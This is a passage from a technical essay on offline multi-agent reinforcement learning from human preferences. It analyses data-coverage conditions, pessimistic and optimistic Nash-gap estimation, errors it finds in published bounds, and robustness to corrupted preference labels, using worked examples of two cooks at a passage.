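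The structure of the rewards can also make coverage easier. Suppose an agent's reward is a sum of terms, one for each agent's action. The learner can then work out the reward of any joint action from the rewards of the equilibrium and of the joint actions that differ from it in one agent's action. With eight agents and five actions each, the rewards of 33 joint actions determine those of all 390,625. In Cui and Du's example, this structure would fix the missing reward at 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.5, which rules out both games.

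### Coverage of rewards and coverage of transitions

To use structure of this kind, the theory of MARLHF assumes a *linear Markov game*. Each state and joint action has a known list of d features, φ(s, a), and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in these features:

$$R_{i,h}(s,a) = \theta_{i,h} \cdot \phi(s,a), \qquad P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \xi_h(s') \cdot \phi(s,a).$$

The learner knows φ but not θ or ξ. A simple choice of φ has one indicator feature for each combination of state and joint action, equal to 1 for that combination and 0 for all others. This imposes no structure, so d is the total number of combinations.

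Coverage is now a matter of which directions in the feature space the data contain. Zhang and colleagues measure it with two matrices, one for rewards and one for the transitions at each step:

$$\Sigma_R = \lambda I + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(\phi(\tau_m) - \phi(\tau'_m)\big)\big(\phi(\tau_m) - \phi(\tau'_m)\big)^\top,$$

$$\Sigma_{P,h} = \lambda I + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big[\phi(s_{m,h}, a_{m,h})\,\phi(s_{m,h}, a_{m,h})^\top + \phi(s'_{m,h}, a'_{m,h})\,\phi(s'_{m,h}, a'_{m,h})^\top\Big].$$

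Here φ(τ) concatenates the features of all H steps of a trajectory, and the small positive constant λ makes the matrices invertible. The reward matrix contains the differences between the features of compared trajectories because labels depend only on differences in total reward. The transition matrix contains the features themselves because each recording shows which state followed.

The uncertainty in a direction x is $\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}$, which is large when the data contain little in that direction. With indicator features and λ = 1, the uncertainty about the transitions from a state and joint action is $1/\sqrt{1+N}$, where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data at that step. It falls from 1 when the pair never appears to 0.1 when it appears 99 times.

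The uncertainty of a policy adds up both kinds over the steps that the policy takes:

$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h} \|\bar\phi_h(s_h, a_h)\|_{\Sigma_R^{-1}} + \sum_{h} \|\phi(s_h, a_h)\|_{\Sigma_{P,h}^{-1}}\right],$$

where $\bar\phi_h$ places the features at the position for step h and fills the other positions with zeros. Zhang and colleagues then measure single-policy coverage by U(π\*), unilateral coverage by the largest U over all changes of π\* by one agent, and uniform coverage by the largest U over all joint policies. Smaller values mean better coverage.

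Nika and colleagues use averages over the behaviour policies instead of sums over the dataset. Their version of unilateral coverage requires the data's matrices to be at least a fixed fraction of the matrices that any single-agent deviation would produce. They explain that a learner with recorded rewards needs only the condition on transitions, whereas preference learning also needs the one on feature differences. (They define a trajectory's features as a sum over steps, although their reward parameters differ from step to step. This calls for a list, as in the formula above.)

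### When every joint action appears but the rewards stay unknown

The following example, which is not from either paper, shows why the reward matrix matters. Two agents act once. Agent 1 chooses x or y and earns 1 for x and 0 for y, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 chooses u or v and always earns 0. All four joint actions appear equally often in the recordings, so the data satisfy even uniform coverage in Cui and Du's sense. But every comparison holds agent 1's action fixed:

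- (x, u) against (x, v),
- (y, u) against (y, v).

Agent 1 receives the same reward in both recordings of each pair, so its labels favor either recording with probability 0.5. The same would be true if the rewards were reversed, with y earning 1 and x earning 0. If the learner chooses x with probability p, its Nash gap is 1 − p in the original game and p in the reversed one, so it is at least 0.5 in one of them. If the dataset included rewards, one recording of each action would show which earns more.

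In a one-step game with indicator features, a graph shows whether the dataset has this problem. Each joint action is a point, and a line joins any two that are compared in the data. If the lines connect all the points, directly or through other points, the comparisons determine every difference in reward, given enough labels. In the example, the points form two separate pairs. Comparisons between (x, u) and (y, u) would join the pairs, and the learner could then find out that x is better.

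Zhang et al. and Nika et al. both assume that the two trajectories in a pair are drawn independently. In a one-step game, independent draws would eventually produce such comparisons. A real dataset might not meet this assumption. For instance, raters might compare only recordings from the same session, with agent 1 following one fixed plan throughout each session. In longer games, even independent draws are not enough. The two-step dataset of Zhan et al., with only (x, y′) and (x′, y), contains every individual choice, but its comparisons don't determine which trajectory is best.

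### The direction that no comparison covers

The first pair of games shows a flaw in the uncertainty measure U. As the number of samples grows, the transition part of U(π\*) shrinks to zero, but the reward part does not. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that, with enough samples, U(π\*) falls below any positive constant in these games.

The games have four indicator features. Write e₁ for the feature vector of (a₁, b₁) and e₄ for that of (a₂, b₂), and suppose that K pairs compare these two joint actions. (Pairs of identical joint actions add nothing.) With λ = 1, the value in Zhang and colleagues' main guarantee, the reward matrix is

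$$\Sigma_R = I + K(e_1 - e_4)(e_1 - e_4)^\top.$$

This matrix multiplies e₁ − e₄ by 1 + 2K and leaves e₁ + e₄ unchanged. Since e₁ is half the sum of these two vectors, its squared uncertainty is

$$\|e_1\|^2_{\Sigma_R^{-1}} = \frac{1}{2(1+2K)} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

More comparisons shrink the first term but have no effect on the second.

| Comparisons K | Uncertainty about the reward of (a₁, b₁) | Uncertainty about its lead over (a₂, b₂) |
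|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 0 |

Uncertainty about individual rewards cannot shrink to zero because preference labels don't determine a constant added to all rewards at a step. Every trajectory has exactly one indicator equal to 1 at each step, so when we subtract one trajectory's indicators from another's, the entries for each step add up to zero. The differences therefore never contain the direction in which all rewards at a step rise together. Even if we compared all four joint actions with each other, the uncertainty about each reward would never fall below 0.5. In general, the uncertainty for some state and joint action at each step is always at least $1/\sqrt{\lambda d}$.

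Comparisons between trajectories miss at least one direction in every linear Markov game, whatever features it uses. The transition probabilities from a state and joint action add up to 1, so if $w_h$ is the sum of $\xi_h(s')$ over all next states, then $w_h \cdot \phi(s,a) = 1$ for every state and joint action. The difference between two trajectories' features at step $h$ then has zero product with $w_h$, so no comparison covers that direction.

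As a result, U does not approach zero even with good data. Its floor shrinks in large games, to 1/625 for 390,625 joint actions, but the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues derive from U multiplies the reward part by a factor that grows like √d, which cancels the benefit. For a one-step game with two agents, indicator features and rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the Nash gap stays above 2 even if we set its unspecified constants to 1. No policy in such a game can have a gap above 2, so the bound is useless there.

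Single-policy coverage is still insufficient despite this flaw, because the two games produce the same data however we measure coverage. The measure should also be repairable. Adding a constant to all of an agent's rewards at one step leaves the Nash gap unchanged, so the measure should ignore such shifts and consider only differences between policies. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* does this for linear Bradley–Terry rewards. Its uncertainty depends on $\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')$, the difference between the average features of two policies, so the constant cancels. The last column of the table shows that this kind of uncertainty falls to zero.

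The same direction causes a problem in Nika and colleagues' definition of uniform coverage, which requires the matrix of feature differences to be strictly positive in every direction. The matrix is always zero in the direction that no comparison covers, so no dataset from a linear Markov game can satisfy the assumption as written. Excluding this direction would probably fix the problem. Their definition of unilateral coverage compares two matrices of differences that are both zero in this direction, so the condition can hold if the inequality means "at least" rather than "strictly greater than".

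### A condition that adapts to the data

Unilateral coverage requires good data on every deviation, including deviations that no sensible agent would make. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* relaxes this for its own problem, in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. Its main offline guarantee depends on the rival policy that the data cover worst. A refined version lets the analysis choose the most convenient rival π′ instead:

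$$\text{shortfall} \le \min_{\pi'} \left[ 4\beta\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*, \pi')}{M}} + \underline{J}(\pi^*, \pi') - \min_{\pi''} \underline{J}(\pi^*, \pi'') \right].$$

The shortfall is how much worse the learned policy does against its strongest rival than the equilibrium policy would. C(π\*, π′) is small if the data cover the equilibrium policy paired with π′, and β is a constant that depends on the family of preference functions. $\underline{J}$ is the lowest score for the equilibrium policy consistent with the data. The last two terms are the penalty for choosing π′ instead of the rival that minimizes $\underline{J}$.

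Suppose the data cover rival A poorly and rival B well, so the first term is 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B. The equilibrium policy might win as little as 25% of the time against A and 46% against B. The objective also penalises policies for moving away from the initial language model. A is very different from that model and receives a penalty of 0.15, while B receives none. The equilibrium policy's lowest scores are then 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 against A and 0.46 against B. Choosing A gives a bound of 0.25. Choosing B adds the 0.06 difference between these scores to its first term, which gives a lower bound of 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. The penalty makes A unattractive as a rival, so the data need not cover it well.

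This is consistent with Cui and Du's result. If the data contain nothing about some rival and no penalty applies, the low estimate for that rival may be zero. Even if a well-covered rival scores 0.5, choosing it then leaves a shortfall of 0.5, the largest possible without penalties. The refinement also requires a game with one decision and two symmetric players. For n agents and H steps, the guarantees of Zhang and colleagues and Nika and colleagues still depend on the worst-covered deviation.

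## Finding an equilibrium with pessimistic estimates

A dataset with unilateral coverage is useful only if a learner can exploit it without knowing which equilibrium it covers. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm for this. It calculates, for every joint policy, an estimate of the Nash gap that is very unlikely to be too low, and then chooses the joint policy with the lowest estimate. Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, had developed the method for datasets with recorded rewards. (Both are also co-authors of the preference paper.)

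### From labels to reward intervals

The learner first fits reward parameters $\hat\theta_i$ to each agent's labels by maximum likelihood. It then keeps every set of parameters close enough to the estimate:

$$\Theta_i = \left\{\theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta_i\|_{\Sigma_R} \le C_R\right\}, \qquad \|x\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}.$$

This confidence region, with radius $C_R$, is like the one that Zhu and colleagues use for a single agent.

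For each step, state and joint action, the learner looks up the lowest and the highest reward that the region allows. Apart from limits on the size of the parameters, these are

$$\underline R_{i,h}(s,a),\ \overline R_{i,h}(s,a) = \hat\theta_i \cdot \bar\phi_h(s,a) \mp C_R\, \|\bar\phi_h(s,a)\|_{\Sigma_R^{-1}}.$$

If the estimated reward is 1, the uncertainty is 0.1 and $C_R$ is 2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

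### Low for the policy, high for the deviations

The Nash gap compares what each agent gets with what it could get by deviating. The algorithm uses a low estimate $\underline V$ for the first and a high estimate $\overline V$ for the second:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \overline V_i^{\,\dagger, \pi_{-i}} - \underline V_i^{\,\pi} \right),$$

where † marks agent i's best response to the others. If all the intervals contain the true values, this *surrogate gap* is at least as large as the true one.

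A low estimate is enough with one agent, but it would fail here. Suppose every recording from the passage shows both cooks going, which earns them nothing. A low estimate also assigns 0 to every unrecorded joint action, so neither cook seems to gain by waiting. The estimated gap is 0, although the true gap is 2. Using only high estimates would fail too. If no recording shows both cooks waiting, a high estimate gives each of them 2 for it, the largest reward in the game. No deviation then seems to be an improvement, although the true gap is 4. Cui and Du believed that their algorithm was the first offline one to use optimistic estimates.

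In a game of several steps, the learner works backwards from the last step. To estimate what follows a joint action, it fits a linear regression that predicts the value of the next state from the features φ(s, a). Writing $\hat{\mathbb E}$ for this prediction, the low estimate for a policy π is

$$\underline V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h(s)}\Big[\underline R_{i,h}(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb E}\big[\underline V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s')\big] - C_P \|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Sigma_{P,h}^{-1}}\Big].$$

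The last term is a penalty for uncertainty about the transitions. The high estimate uses $\overline R$ in place of $\underline R$, adds the uncertainty instead of subtracting it, and lets agent i take its best action while the others follow π:

$$\overline V_{i,h}^{\,\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s) = \max_{a_i} \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i,h}(s)}\Big[\overline R_{i,h}(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb E}\big[\overline V_{i,h+1}^{\,\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s')\big] + C_P \|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Sigma_{P,h}^{-1}}\Big].$$

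Suppose the last step is worth between 0.8 and 1, the step before it gives a reward between 0 and 0.2, and the transition uncertainty is 0.1. With only one action to consider, the low estimate for the two steps is 0 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the high estimate is 0.2 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.3. The width of the interval has grown from 0.2 to 0.6 in one step.

(Zhang and colleagues put the low and high rewards inside the regression. Their proof then relies on a lemma for rewards that are linear in the features, which the lowest reward in a region is not. Adding the rewards afterwards, as above, avoids the problem.)

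### The passage game by hand

Return to the two cooks at the passage, and suppose that rewards are known to lie between 0 and 2. The recordings cover one equilibrium, in which cook 1 goes and cook 2 waits, and both deviations from it. They never show cook 1 waiting while cook 2 goes. Suppose that the learner has arrived at these intervals, with cook 1's first in each cell:

| | Cook 2 goes | Cook 2 waits |
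|---|---|---|
| **Cook 1 goes** | 0 to 0.2, 0 to 0.2 | 1.8 to 2, 0.9 to 1.1 |
| **Cook 1 waits** | 0 to 2, 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.2, 0 to 0.2 |

Take the joint policy in which both go. Cook 1's low value is 0. If it waited instead, it would land in the unrecorded cell, where the high estimate is 2, so its estimated gain is 2. Cook 2's low value is also 0, and it could get up to 1.1 by waiting. The surrogate gap is 2 + 1.1 = 3.1. The other joint policies work the same way:

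| Joint policy | Cook 1's estimated gain | Cook 2's estimated gain | Surrogate gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cook 1 goes, cook 2 waits** | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Each goes with probability 2/3** | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| **Both go** | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1.1 − 0 = 1.1 | 3.1 | 2 |
| **Both wait** | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Cook 1 waits, cook 2 goes** | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 | 0 |

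No other random policy scores below 0.4, so the learner has cook 1 go and cook 2 wait, with a gap of at most 0.4.

The unrecorded cell did not affect the winning score, because neither cook can reach it by deviating alone. A joint policy with poor coverage may get a surrogate gap far above its true gap, as the reverse equilibrium does here, but this only stops the learner from choosing it. So the learner needs good coverage of one equilibrium and the deviations from it, and doesn't have to know in advance which one.

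The dataset therefore also determines which equilibrium the learner chooses. If the recordings had covered both pure equilibria, the learner would have chosen the one with the narrower intervals, regardless of which cook it favoured.

A few recordings of a deviation are enough if they show that it is clearly bad. For example, cook 2's interval for both going could stretch from 0 to 1.1 without changing the winning score, because cook 2's best option would still have a high estimate of 1.1. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) uses a similar observation to get a sharper guarantee. In a two-player matrix game, unilateral coverage means covering the equilibrium's row and column. The paper shows that in favourable cases, the data need to cover only the deviation that looks best under optimistic estimates.

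### The strategy-wise bonus

Cui and Du's method also contains a device that reduces the amount of data needed when agents randomise. Suppose that each of eight agents tosses a fair coin between two actions, which makes 256 joint actions equally likely, and that the dataset contains each of them 100 times. Estimating them separately gives each an uncertainty of about 1/√100 = 0.1, and the average of these uncertainties is also 0.1. But the errors are independent, so they largely cancel in the policy's average value. Cui and Du therefore measure the uncertainty of the whole policy at once. Up to constants, the two measures for a state are

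$$\text{separate: } \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)}{\sqrt{N(a)}}, \qquad \text{strategy-wise: } \sqrt{\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{N(a)}},$$

where N(a) counts the recordings of joint action a. The second is 1/√25,600, or about 0.006, which is 16 times smaller.

Part of this advantage is lost because the estimate has to hold for every policy the algorithm might consider. With eight agents and five actions each, there are 40 individual actions, and this requirement multiplies the uncertainty by roughly √40, or 6.3. The net improvement is then about 2.5 times. If all eight agents randomised evenly over their five actions, the net improvement would be about 100 times.

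The strategy-wise measure is also convex in each agent's own policy, so some deterministic action always gives the highest estimate for a deviation. The learner can find the best response by trying each action, as in the formula above.

Zhang and colleagues describe their algorithm as a variant of this method, but they keep only the surrogate gap. They apply the penalty $\|\phi(s,a)\|$ to each joint action separately and average these penalties to get the policy's uncertainty. A strategy-wise penalty would instead be the norm of the average features, which is never larger than the average of the norms. With one indicator feature for each state and joint action, their guarantee therefore grows with the number of joint actions, a dependence that Cui and Du had removed.

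### The bound and its missing factor

Write W(π) for the uncertainty of a policy with the constants included:

$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h} C_P \|\phi(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Sigma_{P,h}^{-1}} + \sum_{h} C_R \|\bar\phi_h(s_h,a_h)\|_{\Sigma_R^{-1}}\right].$$

With λ = 1, Zhang and colleagues state that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \le 4 \max_{i,\,\pi_i} W(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}),$$

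where $C_R$ is of order $\sqrt{dH}$ and $C_P$ of order $dH$, ignoring logarithms. The proof has four steps.

1. With high probability, the true rewards and transitions lie within the estimated margins. Working backwards from the last step, it follows that $\underline V$ is never above the true value of a policy and $\overline V$ is never below the true value of a best response.
2. The surrogate gap is therefore at least the true gap, for every joint policy.
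3. The learned policy has the smallest surrogate gap, so its true gap is at most the surrogate gap of the equilibrium π\*.
4. The true gap of π\* is zero, so its surrogate gap consists only of estimation error. For each agent, the low value falls short by at most 2W(π\*), and the high value overshoots by at most $2W(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$, where $\pi_i$ is the deviation that looks best. The factors of 2 arise because the centre of an interval can be wrong by as much as the margin that the algorithm then adds or subtracts.

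The last step gives at most 4 max W for each agent, and the proof carries a sum over all n agents until its final line. There the sum disappears. If W is 0.05 for every policy and there are five agents, each agent contributes up to 0.2 and the total is 1, but the printed bound is 0.2. The correct result is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \le 4n \max_{i,\,\pi_i} W(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}).$$

Cui and Du keep this factor in their own theorem. With K recorded episodes, S states and a class Π of policies to search, it reads

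$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \le \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\left[\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) + 4nH^2 S\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\, L}{K}}\,\right].$$

C(π) measures how well the data cover π and its unilateral deviations, and L grows with the logarithm of the size of Π. For the class of all policies, L is roughly the total number of individual actions. But the corollary drops the factor of n, so they conclude that the data requirement grows only linearly with the number of agents. With n restored, K must grow like n² times the total number of actions, or like n³ if every agent has the same number, which is still far slower than exponential growth. The bound of Nika and colleagues under uniform coverage also has a factor of n.

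Cui and Du's theorem takes a minimum over π, so the learner does about as well as the best trade-off between a small gap and good coverage. A policy that is nearly an equilibrium and that the data covers well can therefore serve as the target. The same argument works for preferences, because the third step of the proof can compare the learned policy with any other policy.

Two of the constants in the preference bound also look too small. For the reward radius, the proof cites a lemma by Zhu and colleagues. The lemma's bound contains a factor κ, which grows steeply with the range of total rewards. The citing paper has 1/λ instead of κ, so the factor disappears when λ is set to 1. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, κ is about 22,000, so $C_R$ should be about 22,000 times larger. The number of comparisons that the bound requires then rises by a factor of κ², or about 480 million.

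The transition constant $C_P$ comes from Zhong and colleagues' analysis of two-player zero-sum games, where the estimates need to be accurate only for the values that their algorithm computes. Here they must be accurate for every joint policy, because the algorithm searches all of them and could choose one that fits the noise in the data. Cui and Du account for this with an additional factor for the number of states. The preference bound probably needs a similar factor, or a restriction on the policies.

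### Making the undetermined constant cancel

Even with correct constants, the reward part of W never shrinks to zero, because comparisons don't reveal a constant added to all of an agent's rewards at a step. The algorithm makes this worse by choosing the lowest reward for the policy and the highest for the deviation independently, so the two estimates can include different added constants.

Suppose that cook 1 always goes. The comparisons show that waiting is better for cook 2 than going by some amount g between 0.8 and 1.2, so waiting is the best response. The rewards for waiting and going are c + g and c, but the comparisons don't determine the common level c, and the learner knows only that it lies between 0 and 10. Waiting therefore has a low value of 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 and a high value of 10 + 1.2 = 11.2, so the surrogate gap includes a possible gain of 10.4 for cook 2 even though waiting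 is already the best response.

One repair is to measure rewards against a reference, as Zhu and colleagues do for a single agent. They give the example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). A comparison measures only the difference (0, 1), so the uncertainty about the first action alone grows without limit as λ shrinks. Its uncertainty relative to the second action stays below 1. The other repair is to evaluate both terms of the gap under the same candidate reward, and to look for the candidate that makes the gain largest:

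$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\theta \in \Theta_i} \max_{\pi_i'} \left[ V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}}(\theta) - V_i^{\pi}(\theta) \right].$$

Here V(θ) is the value of a policy if θ is the true parameter. For cook 2, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Low value of waiting | High value of best response | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate estimates** | 0.8 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
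| **Relative to both going** | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| **Same candidate for both** | c + g | c + g | 0 |

In the last row, deviating to "go" would change cook 2's reward by c − (c + g) = −g. The constant c cancels, and because g is positive for every candidate, waiting remains the best response. Using the joint action under evaluation (cook 1 goes, cook 2 waits) as the reference gives the same answer. A less suitable reference leaves some avoidable uncertainty.

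The second repair also leads to a bound that good data can shrink. Let φ(π) be the average feature list of the trajectories that π produces, and suppose for simplicity that the transitions are known. Any two candidates in the region differ by at most $2C_R$ in the norm of $\Sigma_R$, so the same proof gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \le 2 C_R \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\pi_i} \left\| \phi(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) - \phi(\pi^*) \right\|_{\Sigma_R^{-1}}.$$

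Every term is now a difference between two policies, which is what comparisons measure. If the transitions are unknown, the error in estimating them adds a separate term.

In longer games, the reference has to be an average over whole trajectories, and the learner has to compute the uncertainty for the whole policy. Subtracting a reference at each step isn't enough. The labels don't determine how to divide a trajectory's total reward among its steps, so the interval for each step can stay wide. Evaluating the policy's value and the reference under the same candidate reward function meets both requirements automatically. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* similarly uses a single worst-case preference function to score both policies in its two-policy game.

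Measuring uncertainty over the whole policy makes the computation harder. With separate intervals for each step, the learner can find the deviation that looks best by working backwards. The whole-policy uncertainty can't be split this way, and finding the worst candidate means maximising a convex function, which is hard in general.

### Why the search is impractical

The original algorithm can easily score one joint policy, using two backward passes per agent, but there are too many joint policies to score them all. In a game with ten states, five steps and two agents with two actions each, each agent has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, joint policies, not counting random ones.

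Minimising the surrogate gap is hard in general, even with a better search method. With unlimited data, the intervals shrink to points and the surrogate gap becomes the true Nash gap, so minimising it means computing a Nash equilibrium. Cui and Du point out that this is PPAD-hard in general-sum games even when the whole game is known, which means that nobody has found a fast general algorithm for it. An approximate search would be enough, if one were available. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026), which applies the same surrogate to games about forming groups, shows that a search that misses the minimum by some amount adds only that amount to the bound.

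The problem is easier for two-player zero-sum games with recorded rewards, where Cui and Du give an efficient algorithm in which each player uses gradient steps to maximise its low value against the worst opponent. Another option is to restrict Π to a shortlist. A learner with 1,000 candidate policies from other methods could score them all and choose the one with the smallest surrogate gap. If the confidence regions are valid, this would also give an upper limit on how much the agents could gain by deviating.

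Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and their experiments use a different method, so they don't test this one. The algorithm's value is in proving that, with the repaired reward term, enough comparisons covering an equilibrium and its unilateral deviations determine an approximate equilibrium. A positive result like this for preferences needs its own algorithm. The paper suggests that it follows from the corresponding result for recorded rewards, but the argument about generating labels from rewards shows only that preferences are no easier to learn from.

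## Corrupted labels and equilibria that can be computed

The algorithm above assumes that every record in the dataset is genuine, and its search over all joint policies is impractical. Nika and colleagues give three algorithms for datasets in which somebody has tampered with some of the records. The third also replaces the search with a procedure that a computer could feasibly run.

### Corruption and ordinary noise

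The model starts from a clean dataset of M comparisons. An attacker reads all of it, picks up to εM records and changes them in any way, including the states, the joint actions and every agent's label. The learner knows the share ε, which must be below one half, but not which records changed. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, had used the same model for a single agent. (They call it Huber contamination, but in Huber's model the bad records replace random ones, whereas this attacker chooses.)

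Ordinary rater noise is much less harmful than corruption. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 27% of labels are expected to be wrong when one trajectory leads by 1, but these errors are random, so more labels bring the estimate closer to the truth. Corrupted labels can all bias the estimate in the same direction, and their number grows with the dataset. Suppose 1% of the recordings from the passage show both cooks going. An attacker who may change 1% of the records can rewrite all of these recordings so that going looks better to cook 2 than waiting. The learner is misled equally whether that means changing 10 records out of 1,000 or 10,000 out of a million.

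The size of a large lead is especially hard to estimate from corrupted labels. An option with a lead of 5 wins 99.3% of labels, and one with a lead of 10 wins 99.995%. Changing 0.7% of the labels can make one lead look like the other, so with 1% corruption no method can reliably tell them apart using only labels on the pair being compared.

### Trimmed maximum likelihood

All three algorithms first fit each agent's reward with a version of maximum likelihood that ignores the least plausible records:

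$$\hat\theta_i = \arg\max_\theta \ \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)M} \ \sum_{m \in S} \log \sigma\big(o_{i,m}\, \theta \cdot x_m\big), \qquad x_m = \phi(\tau_m) - \phi(\tau'_m).$$

The learner jointly chooses the parameters θ and the set S of records to keep. Finding the best combination is hard in general, so the learner alternates between the two. It keeps the (1 − ε)M records that the current θ fits best, refits θ to them, and repeats until the fit barely improves. It starts from θ = 0, where every label has probability one half, so the first records it drops are arbitrary.

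This works if the attacker changed only labels. If the attacker altered trajectories, the learner needs another safeguard, because a few records with unusual features can strongly influence the fit. The learner therefore robustly estimates the covariance of the feature differences, rescales them to vary equally in every direction, and removes outlying records.

Trimming limits the damage from corrupted labels but can't undo it. For example, an attacker could flip one of 100 labels on a pair with a true lead of 1.

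| Attack | Labels for and against τ | Ordinary estimate | Trimmed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 73, 27 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| **Flips a label for τ** | 72, 28 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| **Flips a label against τ** | 74, 26 | 1.05 | 1.09 |

The trimmed estimate always drops a label from the minority, because those labels fit worst. This reduces the harm from the first attack but slightly increases the harm from the second. Trimming helps mainly by removing wildly implausible labels. A single label that contradicts an estimated lead of 10 adds 10 to the ordinary loss, as much as 32 labels that agree with a lead of 1.

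### With uniform coverage

If the clean data cover every direction of the feature space, the trimmed estimate is close to the true parameters. The first algorithm computes the lowest and highest reward for each step over a ball around this estimate, as the uncorrupted method does. It then works backwards through the game, using robust regression to predict the value of the next state, because the attacker may also have falsified what followed a joint action. Finally, it estimates the Nash gap of every joint policy and returns the policy with the smallest estimated gap.

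(The pseudocode runs the regression on "only the preferred trajectories". Taken literally, this would bias the predictions, since lucky outcomes are more common among preferred recordings. The proof needs all the trajectories from one behaviour policy.)

The reward guarantee is that of Mandal and colleagues, applied to each agent in turn. Let $k_R$ be the spread of the feature differences in the worst-covered direction, divided by H. The guarantee requires $k_R$ to be at least 5ε, which is hard to meet. Features have length at most 1 at each step, so the total spread over all directions is at most 4H. With 10 steps and 10 features, 90 directions remain after we exclude the one per step that no comparison can cover. $k_R$ is therefore at most 4/90, or 0.044, and the guarantee holds only for corruption up to 0.9%.

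It also needs a lot of data. At 0.5% corruption, two agents in this game would need about 17 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors. The requirement grows as ε shrinks because the sampling error has to stay below the error from corruption, which shrinks with ε.

### With unilateral coverage: the search for the worst reward

The second algorithm needs the data to cover only one equilibrium π\* and the deviations from it. The trimmed estimate may then be far from the true parameters in directions that the data don't cover. But the true parameters still explain the labels almost as well as the estimate does, so the learner keeps every θ whose average log-likelihood is within

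$$\zeta = 6\varepsilon H\sqrt{d} + \frac{2d}{M}\log\frac{HM}{\delta}$$

of the estimate's. The second term vanishes as M grows, but the first doesn't. In the game with 10 steps and 10 features, it is 1.9 at 1% corruption. A reward function that is zero everywhere gives each label a log-likelihood of −0.69, and no reward function can score above 0, so the zero function is always in the set. So are functions that mildly reverse every preference. The labels can start to rule out the zero function only when ε is below about 0.37%.

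The square root in the guarantee comes from this looser kind of closeness, which limits the *squared* error in the label probabilities to a multiple of ε. The error itself may therefore be as large as √ε. The robust regression has the same weakness when coverage is not uniform.

The learner then has to pick one reward function from the set to plan with. Nika and colleagues want the worst one, meaning the one that makes the Nash gap largest, on the reasoning that a policy with a small gap even there should have a small gap under the true rewards. The algorithm

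1. starts from a random θ in the set,
2. takes T₁ small steps in a direction meant to increase the gap, returning to the nearest point of the set whenever it leaves,
3. averages the θs it passed through,
4. estimates the gap of every joint policy under this average, with a penalty for uncertain transitions, and returns the policy with the smallest estimate.

Step 2 needs the gradient of the gap, but the gap belongs to a policy that the learner hasn't found yet. Nika and colleagues get around this in two moves. They first substitute the equilibrium π\* for the unknown policy, because they can show that under any θ in the set, π\* and the policy chosen for that θ both have small gaps. With linear rewards, agent i's part of the gap at π\* is

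$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \theta_i \cdot \big[\phi(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) - \phi(\pi^*)\big],$$

and its gradient is the bracket for the best deviation, the change in average features when agent i deviates. The learner doesn't know π\* either. But the recordings cover π\* and its deviations, so the second move replaces the bracket with the difference between the average features of the two behaviour policies, which a robust mean can estimate from the data.

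This substitute is a poor guide to the direction. Suppose that under the first behaviour policy, only cook 1 goes through the passage 60% of the time, both cooks go 20% of the time and both wait 20% of the time. Under the second, these figures are 20%, 40% and 40%. The substitute gradient then raises the reward for cook 1 going alone and lowers the reward for both going. This reduces cook 2's incentive to go, so the gap shrinks when it should grow. Swapping the names of the two behaviour policies would reverse the substitute's direction. The substitute is also the same vector for every agent at every step, regardless of θ.

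The substitute does not weaken the bound, because all the θs in the set give nearly the same values for the differences that the data cover. The gap at π\* is therefore of order √ε for every θ in the set, including the one the search finds.

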